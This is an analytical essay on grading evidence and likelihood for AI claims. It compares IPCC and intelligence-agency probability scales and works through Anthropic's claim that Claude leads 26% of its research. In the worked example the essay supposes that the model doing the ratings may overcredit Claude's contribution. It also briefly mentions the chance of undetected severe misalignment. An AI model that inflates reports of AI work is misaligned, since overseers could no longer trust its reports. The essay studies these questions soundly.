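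Weak findings tend to disappear from the final text. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 sentences with confidence labels from the latest IPCC reports, but had to leave out the "very low" category because almost no sentences carried that label. IPCC guidance encourages such omissions by reserving low ratings for matters of major concern. But a poorly supported finding can still matter a lot. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC noted that it had not assessed how much rapid ice flow could add to sea-level rise. Someone who builds a levee for the middle of the projected range needs to know about the top of it. Many of the most serious claims about AI would be graded Very low, so a record that dropped them would omit what readers most need to see.

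### One word, three ranges

US intelligence analysts use the terms set by Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and British analysts use a "probability yardstick". The table compares the closest terms in the two scales with those of the IPCC.

| Term | IPCC | US (ICD 203) | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest term | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% |
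| Very unlikely (UK: highly unlikely) | 0–10% | 5–20% | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Middle term | About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Very likely (UK: highly likely) | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Highest term | Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% |

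The IPCC would call an event with an 85% probability "likely", while an American analyst would call it "very likely" and a British one "highly likely". The IPCC's ranges overlap, so its authors can call something "likely" even when they think it is nearly certain. The American ranges meet at their edges, but the British ranges have gaps between them, which discourages analysts from arguing over whether a probability is 54% or 56%.

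These differences matter most for rare disasters. Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe misalignment nobody has noticed. Someone who reads that phrase using the American table will think the chance is at least 5%, which would alarm most people, while the IPCC's table allows it to be almost zero.

Both intelligence services also rate confidence separately from likelihood, as high, moderate or low. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. Readers can easily misremember "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" as "an attack is unlikely, or perhaps highly likely".

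### What readers think the words mean

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

An official table does not solve the problem if readers don't use it. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported an experiment in which 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers had the IPCC's table in front of them, and their estimates still differed considerably from it.

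Budescu's team repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages, with more than 10,000 people, and published the results in 2014. The sentences used "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group could consult the table, and another saw the range printed inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". People generally took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range brought their estimates closer to the official meaning, and this pattern was much the same across languages. People who have just read "90%" can be expected to answer with something near 90%, which is a good reason to print the range.

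Two phrases can describe the same chance but give readers different impressions of the evidence behind it. In 2025, Marie Juanchich of the University of Essex and colleagues published eight experiments with more than 4,000 UK residents, comparing climate predictions that used "unlikely" with ones that used a phrase such as "a small probability". "Unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, and participants were more inclined to take it as a sign that scientists disagreed or had weaker evidence.

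A word for likelihood can therefore change what readers believe about confidence, even when the writer has kept the two separate. A developer who writes "it is unlikely that the model can help with an attack" could instead write "there is a small probability, about 10%, that the model can help with an attack". The experiments were about climate, so the size of the effect on AI claims is unknown, but the number would be useful anyway.

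### When governments negotiate the wording

Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers sentence by sentence, which lets them bargain over the uncertainty terms. In the 2021 negotiations, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on the climate. One of the scientists leading the report replied that the sentence was a statement of fact. The delegates agreed to refer to warming of the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system". Saudi Arabia raised such points more persistently than anyone else, and *Uncertainty* describes this as a tactic to slow the proceedings and cast doubt on findings that are hard to quantify.

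There was also pressure for stronger wording. Germany asked why the summary called it "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land will go on warming more than the ocean surface. The authors gave a scientific reason for the weaker wording, explaining that natural variability can be large in the near term.

The usual reply to the criticism is that governments do not control the science. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries, but experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. The authors also have their own reasons to rate the evidence carefully. One told a researcher that having to consider confidence levels when moving statements up into the summary was a "reality check".

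That reply works for sentences that reach the meeting, but not for those that authors leave out beforehand because they expect objections. Findings left out of the summary may still appear in the main report, which governments scrutinize less, so a careful reader can compare the two. AI companies care at least as much about the wording of their own summaries. A grader who has to negotiate with a company should record the grade and the reasons before the negotiation starts, then log any later change and who asked for it.

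### How the two scientific panels on AI mark certainty

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) uses no formal scale of confidence or likelihood in its July report. A disclaimer describes the whole document as a "broad consensus" in which panel members need not endorse every point. To judge how confident the panel is in a particular claim, readers have to rely on words such as "may" and "reportedly", and on a list of seven areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One of these is how far AI increases the risk that private actors will create a pandemic.

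The list is useful, but it covers broad topics and doesn't rate individual findings. The panel states that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons, and that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Rating these two claims separately would show how much better supported one is than the other.

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is somewhat more systematic. Its executive summary, introduction and section on capabilities by 2030 have no formal scale either, but the report identifies evidence gaps and says where experts disagree. It also attributes its probabilities to particular groups, so readers can see how far forecasts differ, which a single adjective wouldn't show. For example, AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two, while skilled generalist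 forecasters gave 8%.

The report's wording is looser elsewhere. It presents four scenarios for 2030, from stalled progress to dramatic acceleration, and calls all of them plausible without giving their probabilities. It also predicts that general-purpose AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, which means a chance of at least 66% by the IPCC's table but at most 75% by the British yardstick.

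The UN panel has reasonable grounds for doing without a scale. The research is young, members may disagree about the ratings, and a formal label can give a weak finding more authority than it deserves. The panel also has to report every year, while an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. But it could start by rating only its main findings. It still has time to adopt a scale, since Oweke notes that it has to write its working methods from scratch, and the UN says its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

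### Grading "Claude leads 26% of the work"

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The August figure was up from under 1% in February. This claim makes a good worked example because it is specific, important and hard for outsiders to check. The grades below are those a careful reader could have given at the end of September.

Anthropic disclosed that its own models rated the work. They counted a quarter of it as led by Claude, and that work was done under human supervision. The ratings are the observation, and the claim that Claude really led a quarter of the work is an inference from them.

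A model might overrate another model's contribution, but a constant bias can't explain the figures. Let p be the true share of work that Claude leads, s the fraction of that work the rater recognises, and f the fraction of other work that it wrongly credits to Claude:

measured share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

In February the measured share was under 1%. If people led nearly all the work that month, f must have been about 1% or less. If f was the same in August, a measured share of 26% would require a true share of at least 25%.

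The error may have changed, though. Anthropic could have used a newer model as the rater, or Claude could have started keeping fuller records of its own part in the work. If f had risen to 20% by August, the true share could be as low as 7.5%. Using the same rater and rules for both months would remove much of this doubt.

It also matters what the 26% is a share of. Suppose that in February people led 99 tasks and Claude led one. If in August people still led 99 and Claude led 35 small extra tasks, its share would be 26%, even though it had taken over none of the human work. A share of the hours people would have needed to do the tasks is more informative than a share of tasks.

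Claude leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean that research goes much faster. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also helped people do the rest 1.5 times as fast, the work would go just over twice as fast overall. The 26% figure is compatible with both speedups. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

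A small outside study is relevant to a more ambitious reading of "leads". In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both resulting studies. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results.

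Two rejections out of two are consistent with a success rate as high as 78%, by the same calculation used for any test with no successes. The judges may also have been harsh on papers that competed with their own. The agents had to produce a whole study, whereas Claude works under supervision at Anthropic. These results are therefore weak evidence against the 26% figure, but they are a reason not to take "leads" to mean "needs no researchers".

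| Statement | Kind | Source | Access | Grade | Main doubt | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models rated under 1% of the work as led by Claude in February and 26% in August. | Observation | Anthropic's post | Summary | Low | Outsiders cannot recount the ratings. | An outsider repeats the count from the same records. |
| Independent people would give similar ratings. | Assumption | None | No outside check known | Very low | The rater may favour Claude. | People rate a random sample without seeing the model's answers. |
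| Claude's share rose a great deal. | Inference | Anthropic's post | Summary | Low | The rater or the records may have changed. | One rater scores both months by the same rules. |
| Claude led about a quarter of the work in August. | Inference | Anthropic's post | Summary | Very low | It needs the assumption above and a fair measure of "work". | The ratings pass that check, and Anthropic reports the share in human hours. |
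| AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research for a sustained period. | Inference | Opus 5.5 system card, which found otherwise | Summary | Very low | The company's own finding is against it. | An outside evaluator measures the pace. |
| Agents can produce a sound research paper without people. | Inference | Kirgis and colleagues | Published study | Very low | Both attempts failed. | Independent reviewers accept such papers in a larger trial. |
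| Claude will lead most of the work by August 2027. | Forecast | Two data points | Summary | Very low | Many different curves fit two points. | Anthropic publishes monthly figures from an unchanged method. |

The claim that Claude's share rose gets a better grade than the claim that it reached a quarter, because it would still hold if the rater exaggerated, as long as the exaggeration did not grow enormously in six months. OpenAI's estimates that its own agents complete more research tasks than in March also support a rise, though OpenAI is another company with an interest in the result.

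Even though the grade is Low, a grader might think there is an 85% chance that Claude's share rose at least fivefold, because such a rise would fit everything else known about these models in 2026.

### Grading "AI now builds AI"

People who read about the 26% may conclude that AI now builds AI. That conclusion needs its own grade, and the grade depends on which of three claims they mean.

If the claim means that AI systems do some of the work of making new AI systems, the evidence for it is graded High. Several competing companies use their models this way, anyone with access to a coding agent can watch it do the same kind of task, and hardly anyone disputes this version of the claim.

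If the claim means that AI does most of the work, the evidence grade is Very low. Even Anthropic's own figure, taken at face value, means that someone other than Claude leads 74% of the work. Public figures from one company also can't support a claim about the whole industry.

The strongest version, that AI systems build their successors without people, also rates Very low. The evidence favours the opposite claim, since Anthropic's definition of "leads" includes human supervision. A grader could reasonably rate "people still direct the development of frontier models" as Moderate, and it would rise to High if outside evaluators embedded in several companies confirmed it.

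People who repeat the slogan can always defend it because its weakest version is true, but many listeners hear the strongest version. The 26% claim, whatever its faults, is at least specific enough to check.

### What to write down, and when to revise it

A grade needs enough information around it for a stranger to know when to stop using it. For the best-supported inference in the table, the record might look like this:

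| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude, under human supervision, rose at least fivefold between February and August 2026. |
| Evidence | Low |
| Likelihood | About 85% |
| Date of grade | 30 September 2026 |
| Model version | The Claude models in use at Anthropic in each of the two months, which the company should name |
| Main doubt | Anthropic's own models made the ratings, perhaps differently in each month. |
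| Regrade if | Anthropic changes the rater or the definition, an outsider checks the ratings, or the company corrects either figure. |
| Latest review | 31 March 2027 |

A new model doesn't make a claim about a fixed period false. Claims in the present tense go out of date much faster. Claims that a model *cannot* do something are especially fragile, because better prompts or tools may overturn them even if the model stays the same. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model from six months ago has about a third of the horizon of the newest one. A claim such as "no public model can do this" should therefore expire at the next major release or after about three months, whichever comes first. A well-documented claim that a named version succeeded at a task doesn't go out of date.

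An expired grade should simply say "expired". Lowering it to Very low would suggest that somebody had looked again and found the evidence weak.

When the grade does change, the old one should stay visible in a log with the reason for the change. Here is such a log for the claim that AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research:

| Date (2026) | New information | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | The Opus 5.5 system card reports no sustained doubling. | Very low |
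| November | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and credits most of the acceleration to AI. | Raised to Low |
| November | Anthropic declares that it has met its threshold for a doubling, based on what it expects from future models. | No change |

METR's estimate is better evidence than a company summary, but its interval includes values well below 2, and METR is very unsure how much of the acceleration came from AI. The opposite claim, that AI has not doubled the pace, would also be rated Low. Anthropic's declaration does not change the grade because it is a forecast. Entries that don't change the grade are worth keeping because they show later readers that the grader saw the news and why it didn't matter.

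The log should also distinguish new evidence from corrected mistakes. In March, METR removed an error from its fitting procedure, which lowered some time horizons by up to 20%. A log that recorded only the new numbers would have made it look as though the models had become weaker.

A grade that changes every week is hard to use in a decision, and a grade revised after each headline will mostly reflect news coverage. Writing the "regrade if" line in advance helps prevent this. It also makes an unwelcome result harder to ignore, because the grader has already said that it would count.

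### How caveats get lost

Careful grades often go wrong after publication, when other people shorten them. A similar error appears within a single report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The body of the report states that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changes this to "over 60% of jobs", omits the United States, and replaces 1940 with 1945. Someone who reads only the summary could easily mistake a US estimate for a global one.

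The same report states that "AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code", citing only a blog post by Google's chief executive. It presents one company's statement about itself as a finding about developers in general, and only the word "reportedly" indicates any uncertainty.

Anthropic's 26% figure could lose its qualifiers in the same way, in three steps. "Anthropic's models rated 26% of its research work as led by Claude, under human supervision" becomes "Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research", then "AI does a quarter of AI research", then "AI now builds AI". Each version is only slightly shorter than the one before, but the first is a statement about ratings, and the last is graded Very low on two of its three readings.

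Readers can't restore a missing label by guessing. Lacombe and colleagues asked three non-experts to guess which of four confidence levels the IPCC had given various statements, and they were right 36% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Language models from 2023 did slightly better, at up to 47%, but overstated the confidence level of the weaker findings. Three people are a tiny sample and those models are long obsolete. Still, the IPCC writes its strong and weak findings in much the same style, so the label has to stay with the sentence.

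Putting the most important caveat in the main clause makes it harder to cut. For example, "Anthropic's own models judged that Claude led 26% of its research work" is more robust than "Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work" followed by a note about the method, because a journalist could only remove the caveat deliberately.

### One source that looks like several

Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. News sites that repeat the 26% figure all rely on one post by Anthropic, so the grade should stay the same however many of them report it.

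Long reference lists can give the same impression. In the UN panel's list, the International AI Safety Report and a study of health questions that people ask a chatbot each appear twice.

People who defend computer networks face this problem every day, because organisations constantly forward warnings to each other. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, asked what to conclude from two medium-confidence warnings about the same threat. They found no clear answer, since the second warning could raise or lower the overall confidence.

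The answer depends on what people believed before, and on whether the second warning is new. Take "medium" to mean 50%, and suppose each sender started with the same estimate and examined separate evidence:

| Starting estimate | After one warning | After two independent warnings | After one warning and a copy of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

In the first row, each sender found evidence that multiplies the odds by nine, from 1 to 9 up to even. Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 81 and raise the probability to 90%. In the second row, each sender found reassuring evidence, and together the two pieces lower the probability to 10%. A copied warning adds no evidence in either case.

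Kantor and colleagues suggest that every report should state whether it is original or derived from an earlier one. A system administrator told them that a state office had asked his organisation to check its own logs for an attack, because finding the same attack there would increase the office's confidence. Such a finding would be real confirmation, because the logs might have contained no trace of the attack.

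A grader of AI claims can apply the same test by tracing each report back to whoever made the measurement. Reports based on the same measurement share one line of the evidence table. A second line is justified only when someone has made a new observation that could have given a different answer.
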